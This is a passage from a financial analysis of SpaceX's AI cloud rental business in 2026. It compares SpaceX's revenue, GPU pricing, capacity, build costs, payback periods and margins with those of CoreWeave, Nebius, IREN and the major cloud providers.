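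Synergy seems to have treated the other companies in the same way. It gave Google 16% of the market, but Google Cloud's full revenue would have been 18%. The difference is roughly $3 billion to $5 billion, and Workspace may account for much of it. Oracle's 4% share matches its infrastructure revenue, while its total cloud revenue would have been about 7% of the market. Synergy's shares are therefore a fairer comparison than the companies' own headline figures.

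The ranking also depends on what Synergy leaves out. Synergy ranks Alibaba one place above SpaceX, even though Alibaba's reported cloud revenue from outside customers, which rose 45% to $7.1 billion, is less than the revenue of SpaceX's whole segment.

SpaceX's share of the market's growth is larger than its share of the market. Synergy found that spending rose 55% in a year, or about $60 billion. Since SpaceX rented out little or no computing a year earlier, its $5.0 billion made up about 8% of that increase. Synergy had put the market at $143 billion in the second quarter, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (2026). The market grew by $25 billion in the third quarter, and the increase in SpaceX's revenue from rented computing equaled about 14% to 18% of that growth, provided that Synergy measured both quarters in the same way.

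These totals may count some money twice. Synergy lists Anthropic as a seller with 2% of the market, or about $3.4 billion, but Anthropic is also a large buyer of computing. When a business pays Anthropic to use Claude, and Anthropic spends part of that money on SpaceX's chips, both payments could be included in the $168 billion. Final customers would then have spent less on cloud services than the total, and some of SpaceX's market share would come from the same customer spending as Anthropic's, though SpaceX's earnings would be unchanged.

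## How large is it beside CoreWeave and other specialist providers?

CoreWeave is a neocloud, so it is a closer match for SpaceX's computing business than Amazon or Microsoft. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $3.661 billion, up 168% from $1.365 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Says Jim Cramer Is Less Skeptical of CoreWeave After Earnings* (2026). In the same months, Customer B paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion, 37% more than CoreWeave's revenue from all its customers. The $5.03 billion excludes SpaceX's revenue from its other computing customers and from Grok, Cursor and X.

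| Seller | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, rented computing (estimated) | $5.0–6.1 billion | +210% to +280% |
| CoreWeave | $3.66 billion | +42% |
| Nebius | $0.98 billion | +68% |
| IREN, AI cloud only | $0.20 billion | +182% |

Revenue at Amsterdam-based Nebius rose 571% in a year, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*. Its AI cloud brought in $974 million, nearly all of the total, according to 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). IREN, an Australian company that still mines Bitcoin, reports these months as the first quarter of its fiscal 2027. The table leaves out its $28 million in mining revenue, which Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* reports separately.

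The table doesn't rank the whole industry, because several neoclouds, including Lambda, are private and don't have to publish quarterly results. In August, Lambda was in talks to raise up to $3 billion before a stock market listing planned for 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*). It hoped to be valued at around $12 billion, and a private company of that value is unlikely to have revenue anywhere near SpaceX's.

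The three specialists in the table together earned $4.84 billion, slightly less than Customer B paid. SpaceX's lead is very recent. In the second quarter, CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*, while SpaceX's cloud services agreements brought in $1.6 billion. Over the next three months, CoreWeave added about $1.1 billion in quarterly revenue, its largest competitors in the table added about $0.5 billion together, and SpaceX added at least $3.4 billion.

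SpaceX will probably also finish ahead for the full year. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026, up from the $12.4 billion to $13.2 billion it forecast in August, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Suppose Customer B pays SpaceX no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and Google pays its full fee from October. Even counting nothing from smaller customers after June, SpaceX's rented computing would bring in:

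$1.6 billion + $5.0 billion + $5.0 billion + $2.8 billion = $14.4 billion.

If Google's payments started a month late, the total would still be about $13.5 billion.

CoreWeave had less revenue than SpaceX despite strong demand. In August, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as sold out (Gerut, 2026). Nebius told shareholders in November 2025 that only a lack of available capacity had limited the size of a new contract, TechInformed reported. Like SpaceX, these companies grow about as fast as they can get chips working. At the end of June, CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of active power and SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate compute, some of which it used for Grok. The two companies measure capacity differently, but SpaceX's lead in revenue clearly did not come from starting the quarter with far more capacity.

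### Who are the customers?

Both companies depend on a few very large buyers. CoreWeave's top two customers supplied about 77% of its revenue in 2024, according to an extract from its annual report in *Wiki/Primary documents*. The top three supplied about 73% in 2023. CoreWeave expected a limited number of customers to keep dominating its revenue.

SpaceX depends even more heavily on one buyer. If rented computing brought in $5.3 billion to $5.8 billion, the range that best fits the evidence, Customer B accounted for 87% to 95% of it. All the other computing customers together paid $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion. SpaceX is the largest seller in this group, but without Customer B it would rank below Nebius and above IREN.

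CoreWeave's customers include AI developers and large technology companies with other sources of income. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta among its buyers. Meta initially committed to pay up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031. Customer B would pay that much in eight and a half months at its average rate for the third quarter. CoreWeave's 2024 percentages may overstate its present dependence on two buyers, since the Meta contract and another OpenAI agreement came later.

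Google's contract should give SpaceX a second major customer in the fourth quarter. Google would pay $2.76 billion a quarter, about 75% of CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic's fee is also rising, and once both contracts reach their full fees, Anthropic will pay about 77% of the combined $12.1 billion a quarter. SpaceX will then depend on Anthropic less than it did in the third quarter, but about as much as CoreWeave depended on its two largest customers combined in 2024.

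### What else do they sell with the chips?

CoreWeave sells software for scheduling and monitoring work across thousands of chips. In 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, whose tools let developers record and compare their training runs. Nebius serves developers who want a few GPUs by the hour as well as companies that reserve large blocks. For a business with a small technical team, tools and support can matter as much as the price of the chips.

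SpaceX's biggest customers probably need few of the services that CoreWeave offers. Anthropic and Google already run huge computing systems with their own software and engineers, and mainly lack working chips. SpaceX could therefore reach its present size without building those services. This approach would work less well if SpaceX wanted thousands of ordinary businesses as customers. A customer that brings all its own software can also leave more easily when its contract ends.

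IREN's AI cloud business seems to include quite different services. Of its $200 million in AI cloud revenue, $135 million came from cloud services and $65 million from leasing, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). Accounting rules generally treat a contract as a lease when it gives the customer control of particular equipment for a set time, so about a third of this revenue came from something close to renting out machines. SpaceX calls its contracts services agreements, but in practice its customers get something fairly similar to rented machines.

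The companies also obtain their sites in different ways. CoreWeave rents data center space from many outside providers and has been acquiring more land with its own power supply. Renting lets it expand in several places at once without constructing every building, but it depends on the landlords' schedules. IREN entered the AI business with sites and power connections it had developed for Bitcoin mining. In the latest quarter, its AI revenue nearly tripled while its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million. SpaceX controls how quickly its Colossus sites grow, which helps explain how it delivered so much capacity to one customer within months. However, it has fewer places to put a customer if something goes wrong in Memphis or Southaven.

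The clearest difference is that SpaceX has its own AI model, Grok, while CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN have no equivalent. A lab that rents from those three need not worry that its provider will want the chips back to train a rival model, or will learn something useful from how the lab uses them. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX protect its models and data, but SpaceX could still give Grok priority when new capacity opens or an agreement expires.

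So far this conflict has not kept away the largest buyers. Anthropic and Google both signed with SpaceX knowing that it was training Grok. AI developers already buy from competitors. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from Google, which develops Gemini. SpaceX may lose more business over the conflict when chips are plentiful and a lab can get the same capacity from a seller without a model of its own.

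### Is SpaceX a neocloud?

The case for calling SpaceX a "neo cloud" rests on what it sells and how few customers it has. Scott (2026), in *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord*, applied the term in June because SpaceX was supplying Anthropic from both Colossus sites. SpaceX was still training Grok-5 at Colossus II, so Anthropic had not taken all of both sites.

Musk's plans also support the label. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported that he was reluctant at first but has since embraced the neocloud business, and that SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft. A company that was only renting out idle capacity between training runs would have less reason to look for another customer of that size. Together with the additional agreements SpaceX reported in the third quarter, the talks suggest that it intends to keep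 renting out computing.

SpaceX is arguably not a neocloud, because a neocloud's main business is renting out AI chips and SpaceX's isn't, at least so far. Nebius got 99% of its third-quarter revenue from its AI cloud, and IREN got 88%. Rented computing made up only 34% to 42% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion total revenue. SpaceX can also use chips it doesn't rent out for Grok, whereas CoreWeave has no comparable use for capacity that a customer gives up.

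CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 40% in the month before its November results. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) linked the fall to fears that rising interest rates had made it harder to raise money. CoreWeave still makes a net loss and has little income outside AI to offset it. SpaceX faces many of the same risks in its computing business, but it would still have income from Starlink's customers if GPU rental prices collapsed.

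On balance, SpaceX owns a neocloud business but is not itself a neocloud, though that could change quickly. Adding Google's full fee to the third-quarter figures, with everything else unchanged, would raise rented computing to between 45% and 51% of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic's increasing payments would raise that share further. IREN went through a similar change when its AI revenue overtook its Bitcoin income, although SpaceX's other businesses are much larger and still growing.

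### Why the industry's revenues cannot be added up

Adding SpaceX's revenue to that of the neoclouds and hyperscalers would overstate how much the world spends on AI computing, because these companies buy from one another.

Adding Microsoft's revenue to that of the specialist providers counts some spending twice, because Microsoft rents computing from them. In 2025 it agreed to rent AI infrastructure from Nebius for $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion, and it also rents from CoreWeave. If a bank pays Microsoft $100 to run an AI model, and Microsoft pays Nebius $60 for the use of its chips, the two companies' combined revenue is $160, although the bank spent only $100.

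Both companies have reported their revenue correctly. Microsoft records its $60 payment as a cost, which reduces its profit but not its revenue. To find what final customers spent, you would have to subtract every payment that one seller made to another for capacity it resold. The companies don't publish those payments in enough detail to do this.

Purchases between cloud companies don't always cause double counting. If Microsoft used the Nebius chips to train its own model, it would record no cloud revenue from that work, and the $60 would count only once in the two companies' combined cloud sales. The same distinction will apply to Google, which has a contract to buy computing from SpaceX and also competes with it in selling computing and developing models. If Google uses the capacity to serve its cloud customers, some of the same spending will appear in both Google Cloud's revenue and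 SpaceX's. If Google uses it for its search engine or to train Gemini, the spending will appear only in SpaceX's revenue.

Synergy's market total includes Anthropic's sales, which overlap with those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX because Anthropic buys computing from all four. For example, a software company might pay Anthropic $100 for Claude, and Anthropic might pay Amazon and SpaceX $30 each for computing. Those two payments are separate and can be added together, but adding Anthropic's $100 as well would count the $60 twice. A total for AI computing should therefore leave out Anthropic's sales, while a total for customers' spending on AI should include them and leave out Anthropic's payments for computing.

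Double counting does not affect the comparison between SpaceX and CoreWeave, because each company's revenue is what its own customers paid it. It also does not change the finding that Customer B paid more than CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN earned together, because any sales of capacity among those three would put their combined revenue from outside the group below $4.84 billion.

Shared customers matter more when investors treat rising revenue at several sellers as separate evidence of demand. An AI developer that raises new money can increase its spending with SpaceX, Amazon and Google in the same quarter, and all three will then report faster growth because of one buyer's decision. If the developer later ran short of money, it could cut spending with all three at once.

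## What do customers pay for each chip and each gigawatt?

Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $11.46 an hour for each GPU, more than twice the $5.27 an hour in Anthropic's June terms. Both figures are averages, found by dividing each contract's monthly fee by the number of GPUs.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, put Anthropic's block at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. The final prospectus gave the same number, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google's block has about 110,000, as Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reported from SpaceX's filing. An average month has 730 hours, so the prices are:

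Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 ≈ $3,850 a month, or $5.27 an hour.

Google: $920 million ÷ 110,000 ≈ $8,360 a month, or $11.46 an hour.

Some accounts of the Anthropic deal imply a higher price because they use an older GPU count. Bavto (2026), writing for the data center directory Baxtel, described the $1.25 billion as rent for the first Colossus site and its 220,000 or more GPUs, which would be $7.78 per GPU per hour. Anthropic announced about that many GPUs in May, but the fee in the prospectus covers capacity at both Colossus sites. Anthropic now pays more under a larger deal, so its price per GPU may also have changed.

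Anthropic's fee is fixed, so if it kept its GPUs busy 80% of the time, each hour of GPU use would cost it about $6.60.

SpaceX's third-quarter revenue may include some money from Google, because Reuters reported that Google's capacity would build up through September "at a reduced fee".

### Why does Google pay so much more?

The most obvious reason is that Anthropic rents many older chips. According to Wccftech, the first Colossus site has Nvidia's older H100 and H200 GPUs and only about 30,000 of the newer GB200s. Colossus II has more than 550,000 GPUs, all GB200s or the still newer GB300s.

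*SpaceX*, from the investor's newsletter robonomics, used this mix to estimate which GPUs Anthropic rents. It assumed that Anthropic rents the whole first site, which has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, and gets its other 95,000 GPUs from Colossus II. About 200,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs would then be older models (H100s and H200s). Google's are probably all newer, although SpaceX's filing lists them only as "NVIDIA GPUs".

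The age of the chips probably explains a good part of the price difference, but not all of it. If Anthropic paid Google's price for its 125,000 newer GPUs, they would cost about $1.05 billion a month, leaving roughly $205 million for the 200,000 older ones, or $1.40 an hour each. That is about an eighth of the price of a newer GPU, which seems too little when customers are short of chips. If an older GPU rented for half as much as a newer one, Anthropic would be paying about $7.60 an hour for each newer GPU, and Google's price would still be 50% higher.

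The services included in each fee are unlikely to explain the rest. Anthropic's fee covers ordinary processors, a very large amount of storage and fast networking. Google's fee covers processors, memory and "other related components". The descriptions don't give quantities, but nothing in them suggests that Google gets more with each GPU than Anthropic does.

SpaceX's bargaining position may matter more. In its original prospectus, SpaceX described the Anthropic agreements as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", which it changed to "a portion of the compute capacity" in the amended version. A seller with idle chips and no large outside customer has good reason to accept a lower price, especially from a buyer that wants three times as many GPUs as the next one. By the time Google signed a month later, SpaceX had already rented out much of its capacity.

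Prices may also have been rising. Root, in *Inside Alphabet's Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Deal With SpaceX*, drew that conclusion from the two contracts. Musk later told analysts that demand for memory chips was growing about ten times as fast as output. That kind of shortage could raise rents quickly, but two contracts for different chips are weak evidence that rents doubled within a month.

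Google also reportedly owned around 6% of SpaceX, as robonomics noted, and it signed the contract a week before the shares began trading. A shareholder has some interest in a contract that makes the company look more valuable. There is no evidence that this affected the price, and Google clearly needed the chips, but it is a reason to be careful about treating $11.46 as the market rate.

### How do these prices compare with other sellers'?

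Google agreed to pay a little more than small customers were paying elsewhere at the time. In June, CoreWeave listed four GB200s at $42 an hour, or $10.50 each, and Spheron, a smaller provider, listed them at $9.08 each. Google's price was 9% above CoreWeave's and 26% above Spheron's.

Those percentages understate the premium, because CoreWeave's and Spheron's prices are for on-demand capacity, which a customer can rent for just a few hours. Customers who reserve a large block for years normally get a discount. Google reserved 110,000 GPUs and still paid more than the list price, presumably because no one else could supply so many at once. Google can also leave its contract early, which is worth paying something for.

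Anthropic seems to consider its short-term computing expensive, although its $5.27 is low compared with those list prices. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's amended listing documents, the company buys costlier short-term computing when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Anthropic put this at $5.0 billion for the quarter. Customer B paid SpaceX almost exactly that amount for July to September, so most of Anthropic's short-term spending may well have gone to SpaceX. If so, Anthropic pays SpaceX more than it pays its long-term suppliers, even under the cheaper of the two contracts.

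Reflection AI's smaller contract gives a hint about prices since June. The company agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July for GB300s. That would rent about 18,000 of them at Google's price per GPU, or about 39,000 at Anthropic's. Robonomics estimated that the fee would buy 140 to 250 megawatts, which is too high because Robonomics divided the payments for the whole contract by a price for one year. On its own assumptions, the range should be about 40 to 70 megawatts.

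If Reflection paid its full fee from July, it would account for $450 million of the roughly $1 billion in third-quarter revenue that remains after subtracting Customer B, advertising, Cursor and subscriptions.

### How much capacity does SpaceX have?

GPU prices are hard to compare across companies because the chips differ so much. Revenue per gigawatt partly avoids this problem, since a newer GPU does more work but also uses more power.

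SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate compute on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the company calculates this by multiplying the number of GPUs installed at the end of the quarter by the full power draw of each. The figure leaves out the power used for cooling, electrical losses and everything else in the building.

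| Date | Nameplate compute |
|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 0.3 GW |
| June 30, 2025 | 0.4 GW |
| September 30, 2025 | 0.6 GW |
| December 31, 2025 | 0.8 GW |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW |

Capacity nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, while the AI segment's revenue rose more than ninefold, so most of the revenue growth came from earning more on each gigawatt.

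In August, SpaceX told investors that it expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026). In October, it raised that figure to between 2.5 and 3 gigawatts. The higher figure is consistent with its chip orders. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that the 660,000 new GPUs would bring SpaceX's total to nearly 1.44 million. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that each GPU draws 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so the new ones would add 0.9 to 1.3 gigawatts.

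Musk's larger targets refer either to the computing that the sites could support or to the computing installed in them. In August he spoke of having 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, or about 15 after delays. His target for installed computing by the end of 2027 was closer to 10 gigawatts than 5, and in October he said he would be surprised by less than 13.

### How much does each gigawatt earn?

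The table shows third-quarter revenue multiplied by four and divided by capacity at the start and end of the quarter. CoreWeave's figure of 1.5 gigawatts of active power is from June, and the company had probably added more by September.

| Seller | Run rate | Per GW of June 30 capacity | Per GW of September 30 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, whole segment | $30.2 billion | $21.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
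| SpaceX, rented computing (estimated) | $20.1–24.4 billion | $14.4–17.4 billion | $11.8–14.4 billion |
| CoreWeave | $14.6 billion | $9.8 billion | Lower, if it added power |

SpaceX earned about 50% to 80% more from rented computing per gigawatt of June capacity than CoreWeave did. SpaceX's figure for the whole segment is even higher because it includes advertising and Cursor.

Part of SpaceX's lead may come from how the two companies count gigawatts. SpaceX counts the chips it has installed. CoreWeave's measure, active power, is generally based on the electricity supplied to working data centers, so it can include power for cooling or for space where chips haven't been installed yet. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of AI hardware and needs another 25 for cooling and losses. Its nameplate compute would be 100 megawatts, but a measure based on electricity supply would give 125. If CoreWeave's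 1.5 gigawatts includes the same proportion of overhead, it has 1.2 gigawatts of hardware and earns about $12.2 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's lead would then shrink to about 18% to 43%.

But Grok lowers SpaceX's figure, because the 1.7 gigawatts includes every chip that trains or runs Grok, and those chips earn no rent. The June contracts with Anthropic and Google cover 435,000 GPUs, while SpaceX had roughly 780,000 in September if Morales's totals are right. Smaller customers and Anthropic's later expansion use some of the remaining 345,000. SpaceX was also preparing chips for customers who had not yet started paying the full fee, and a GPU installed on September 29 counts as much toward the 1.7 gigawatts as one that ran all quarter.

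SpaceX earns much more per gigawatt that it actually rents out. Robonomics estimated that Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs draw about 590 megawatts, which makes the June contract worth roughly $25 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, SpaceX could have earned its third-quarter revenue from rented computing with 0.8 to 1.0 gigawatts, about half of its capacity in September. For Google, Robonomics gave a figure of $44 billion if each GPU uses about 2.3 kilowatts, or $50 billion if each uses about 2.0.

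At its list price, CoreWeave would also earn far more per gigawatt than it actually does. A GB200 rented at $10.50 an hour all year earns about $92,000, or $46 billion per gigawatt at 2 kilowatts each. CoreWeave earned about a fifth of that. In a comment on robonomics's analysis, a reader noted a similar gap and suggested that CoreWeave had signed its long-term contracts earlier, when prices were lower. That is plausible, and older chips and unfinished sites would widen the gap. SpaceX signed its large contracts during a shortage, so its higher revenue per gigawatt may be due more to when it sold than to how well it runs its data centers. CoreWeave could start to catch up with SpaceX as its old contracts expire.

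Musk expects the price to go up. In August he guessed that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would bring in "somewhere between $30 and $50" per watt. He gave no time period, but if he meant a year, this is $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) connected 10 gigawatts with more than $300 billion of annualized revenue, which is also about $30 billion per gigawatt. The price in Anthropic's June contract is slightly below Musk's range, and the price in Google's is within it. It is unclear whether SpaceX could get close to what Google pays for ten times the roughly 0.2 gigawatts that Google's contract covers.

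### What does a gigawatt cost to build?

The lowest cost figure for SpaceX comes from a draft of its prospectus. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the research firm PitchBook saw a draft in which SpaceX said it had built the first two clusters of Colossus II for $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar called this roughly four times better than the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million. SpaceX later deleted the number, and in the published version it says only that "data center construction costs" per megawatt at Colossus II were considerably lower than industry benchmarks.

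Morningstar combined the $2.7 million with Anthropic's fee and concluded that SpaceX could recover its AI spending in under a month. But it also said that payback would take 2.2 months at double the cost, which implies 1.1 months at the original cost, slightly over a month.

The bigger problem is that $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly leaves out the chips. At 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per GPU, it comes to $3,800 to $5,400 per GPU, far less than Nvidia charges for the GPU alone. The figure is plausible for the building and its power and cooling equipment. But Anthropic's fee also covers the use of the chips, so Morningstar counted the chips in the fee but not in the cost. Morningstar also applied a cost from Colossus II to a contract that probably gets most of its GPUs from the first Colossus site.

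Estimates that include the chips are about ten times higher. Cape Fear Advisors put the full cost at $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per gigawatt. The upper figure is the AI segment's total capital expenditure through September ($58.8 billion) divided by 1.7 gigawatts. It is too high because some of that money went into sites SpaceX had not finished.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated the lower figure from SpaceX's fourth-quarter targets. It divided the AI segment's share of the least SpaceX expected to spend by the most capacity SpaceX might add. The result is probably too low, because SpaceX also received $3.9 billion of equipment in the first half of 2026 through leases and other financing that do not appear in its capital expenditure. Robonomics used $29 billion, which is close to the middle of the range, and attributed the number to the investment firm ARK.

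Dividing one quarter's spending by the capacity added in that quarter gives a misleading cost per gigawatt, because much of the money was for capacity that will open later. The AI segment spent $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes, and added 0.3 gigawatts, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX aims to have far more power and cooling equipment than GPUs, because the GPUs are the expensive part and it wants to be able to use them as soon as they arrive.

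SpaceX may still build more cheaply than its competitors. Cape Fear Advisors cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt for CoreWeave. For Nscale, another specialist provider, it estimated $28 billion for equipment alone and $37 billion in total at one site. If SpaceX saves $8 million per megawatt on construction, as the deleted figure implies, it saves about $8 billion per gigawatt. That would be a large advantage, but the chips would still make up most of the cost.

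### Does the investment pay for itself in a year?

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in August that the company was getting "less than a one-year payback" on its capital. He compared the spending to the cost of goods sold, the direct costs a company expects to recover as soon as it makes a sale. But owners of conventional rented data centers plan over 10 to 15 years, according to Bavto.

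Johnsen didn't say which costs he was counting, and Bavto pointed out that they might include the power plant, cooling, land and financing, or only the GPUs. It is also unclear whether Johnsen meant revenue or what remains after running costs. The table uses the most generous reading, revenue alone, and shows how many months of it SpaceX would need to cover the full cost of a gigawatt.

| Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Cost of $22.5 billion | Cost of $29 billion | Cost of $34.5 billion |
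|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (Google) | 5 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| $25 billion (Anthropic, June terms) | 11 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| $17.8 billion (whole segment, third quarter) | 15 months | 20 months | 23 months |

Johnsen's claim is believable for the Google contract, even with the cost of the chips included. For Anthropic's June terms, it holds only near the lowest cost estimate, although the older chips Anthropic rents may have cost less per gigawatt than newer ones. It does not yet hold for SpaceX's AI business as a whole, which also has to support Grok and newly opened capacity. At its third-quarter revenue, CoreWeave would need about three years to cover the cost estimated by Goldman Sachs.

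Running costs lengthen the payback, and a single GPU is enough to show by how much. At $29 billion per gigawatt, each watt costs $29. A newer GPU that draws 2 kilowatts therefore costs about $58,000, including its share of the building, power equipment and network. At Google's price, revenue alone would cover this in:

$58,000 ÷ $8,364 a month ≈ 6.9 months.

The running costs here are assumptions, chosen to be realistic rather than taken from SpaceX's accounts. If cooling and losses add a quarter to the GPU's power use, it needs 2.5 kilowatts, or 1,825 kilowatt-hours a month. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $146. SpaceX generates power for Colossus II with its own gas turbines, so its true cost depends on fuel and equipment prices. Suppose that staff, repairs, insurance and everything else cost a tenth of the original $58,000 each year, or $483 a month. Running costs then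 total $629 a month, and the payback becomes:

$58,000 ÷ ($8,364 − $629) ≈ 7.5 months.

Doubling the running costs would extend this to only 8.2 months. Electricity would account for less than 4% of Google's fee, even at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The rent affects the payback time much more. If SpaceX rented out the same GPU at Anthropic's June average of $3,846 a month, it would recover the $58,000 in 15 months on revenue alone, or 18 months after running costs. To recover it within a year after running costs, SpaceX would have to charge about $5,460 a month, or $7.48 an hour. That is 35% less than Google pays and 42% more than Anthropic's average.

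These periods start when the customer begins paying the full fee. SpaceX has to buy and install the GPU first, and Google's contract began with months at a reduced fee. If SpaceX paid for everything three months before the first full payment, it would get its money back from Google about ten and a half months after spending it, before interest and tax.

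## How much of the revenue is profit?

SpaceX's Super Intelligence segment made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 5.7% of its revenue. It had lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, when the division that includes Starlink was the only part of SpaceX making money, as The Next Web noted.

AI still accounts for a much smaller share of SpaceX's profit than of its revenue. Gerut put the whole company's operating income at $2.79 billion, and according to EconoTimes the Starlink division earned $2.37 billion of that. The space business roughly broke even, so the AI segment supplied only about 15% of the operating income, compared with 52% of the revenue.

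| Quarter of 2026 | AI segment revenue | Operating income | Adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $0.82 billion | −$2.47 billion | −$0.61 billion |
| April–June | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion | $1.15 billion |
| July–September | $7.56 billion | $0.43 billion | about $5.1 billion (estimated) |

The estimate in the last row starts from the whole company's adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion, reported in Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026). In the second quarter, depreciation, share-based pay and the other costs that this measure leaves out came to about $1.3 billion in SpaceX's other two segments. If that amount stayed the same, the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA was:

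$8.8 billion − $2.79 billion − $1.3 billion + $0.43 billion ≈ $5.1 billion.

The segment's adjusted EBITDA was about two thirds of its revenue, while its operating margin was under 6%. Most of the difference is probably depreciation, which is a real cost for a company that has to replace its chips every few years. The blog Live in the Future made this point after the second quarter, when the segment's adjusted EBITDA margin of about 44% looked better than the operating margin of Amazon's cloud. Those margins measure different things, and operating income is better for comparing sellers of computing.

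### Why didn't more of the new revenue become profit?

The first contracts cost SpaceX very little to fulfill because it already owned the chips and was already paying to power them. Between the first and second quarters, the segment's revenue rose by $1.74 billion and its adjusted EBITDA by $1.76 billion, so running costs barely changed. On its second-quarter earnings call, SpaceX (2026) attributed the "high incremental EBITDA margins" on its new hosting deals to renting out capacity that was already available.

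The next $5.0 billion of revenue improved operating income by $1.7 billion, or 34 cents per added dollar, compared with 69 cents the quarter before, because the segment's costs rose from $3.8 billion to $7.1 billion in three months. EconoTimes reported that costs were $4.6 billion higher than a year earlier, mainly because SpaceX kept building computing infrastructure.

Cursor also raised the segment's costs from August 14. It added salaries and share awards, and accounting rules require a buyer to charge part of the purchase price against profit over several years, for assets such as acquired software and customer relationships. On a $60 billion purchase that charge could be large, and it isn't a cost of renting out chips.

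### What does the rented computing earn?

The 5.7% margin covers the whole segment, including training Grok models, running X and developing Cursor. Renting out computing almost certainly has a higher margin. Calculating it exactly would require three figures from SpaceX: its revenue from cloud services agreements, the depreciation and running costs of the chips its customers use, and those customers' share of common costs. The third figure depends partly on how SpaceX chooses to divide those costs. SpaceX has used Colossus II for both Grok and Anthropic, for example, and could divide the cost of the turbines and buildings by power use, number of chips or floor space.

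A rough estimate is still possible, because the segment rented out little or no computing in the first quarter. It lost $2.47 billion then, mostly on Grok and X. If those activities lost the same amount in the third quarter, everything else earned:

$0.43 billion + $2.47 billion = $2.9 billion.

That would be 50% to 55% of the $5.3 billion to $5.8 billion that rented computing probably brought in. The estimate is too high in one respect, because the first-quarter loss included the cost of chips that SpaceX later rented to Anthropic. If those chips cost $700 million a quarter, the margin falls to about 40%. But SpaceX has probably spent more on Grok since the spring, and Cursor may be losing money. Both would make the true margin on renting higher. A margin of 40% to 55% seems reasonable, though it could easily be wrong by ten points.

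Morningstar published a stronger version of this argument from PitchBook, which called the Anthropic deal proof that the data centers are a commercial asset whatever happens to SpaceX's models. The third-quarter accounts support the view that renting them out makes money. However, SpaceX bought the first chips for Grok, so the early contracts are weak evidence of how profitable a data center built for customers from the start would be.

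### How do the margins compare?

AWS earned $17.8 billion in operating income on revenue of $46.0 billion, a margin of about 39%. Google Cloud earned $3.6 billion in operating income on revenue of $15.2 billion, or 24%, in the third quarter of 2025, before its revenue doubled. Microsoft does not disclose a margin for Azure.

These margins cover a different mix of products from SpaceX's. Storage, databases and business software need fewer expensive chips than AI does, and customers often keep using them for many years. The companies also account for the cost of developing AI models differently. Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported general AI model development separately from Google Cloud, so Google Cloud's margin excludes most of the cost of developing Gemini. SpaceX's segment includes all of Grok's costs. Moving those costs elsewhere in SpaceX's accounts would make the segment look far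 more profitable, but the company would have no more money.

CoreWeave has no model to pay for, which makes it the best guide to the profit on renting out chips. It reported a net loss of $709 million for the third quarter, but that is after $846 million of net interest, whereas a segment's operating income is measured before any interest. Adding the interest back gives:

−$709 million + $846 million = $137 million.

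CoreWeave therefore made a profit before interest of about 4% of its $3.66 billion revenue. This calculation ignores tax and one-off items, so the company's operating income may differ somewhat.

| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating income | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| SpaceX, rented computing (estimated) | $5.3–5.8 billion | $2.2–2.9 billion | 40–55% |
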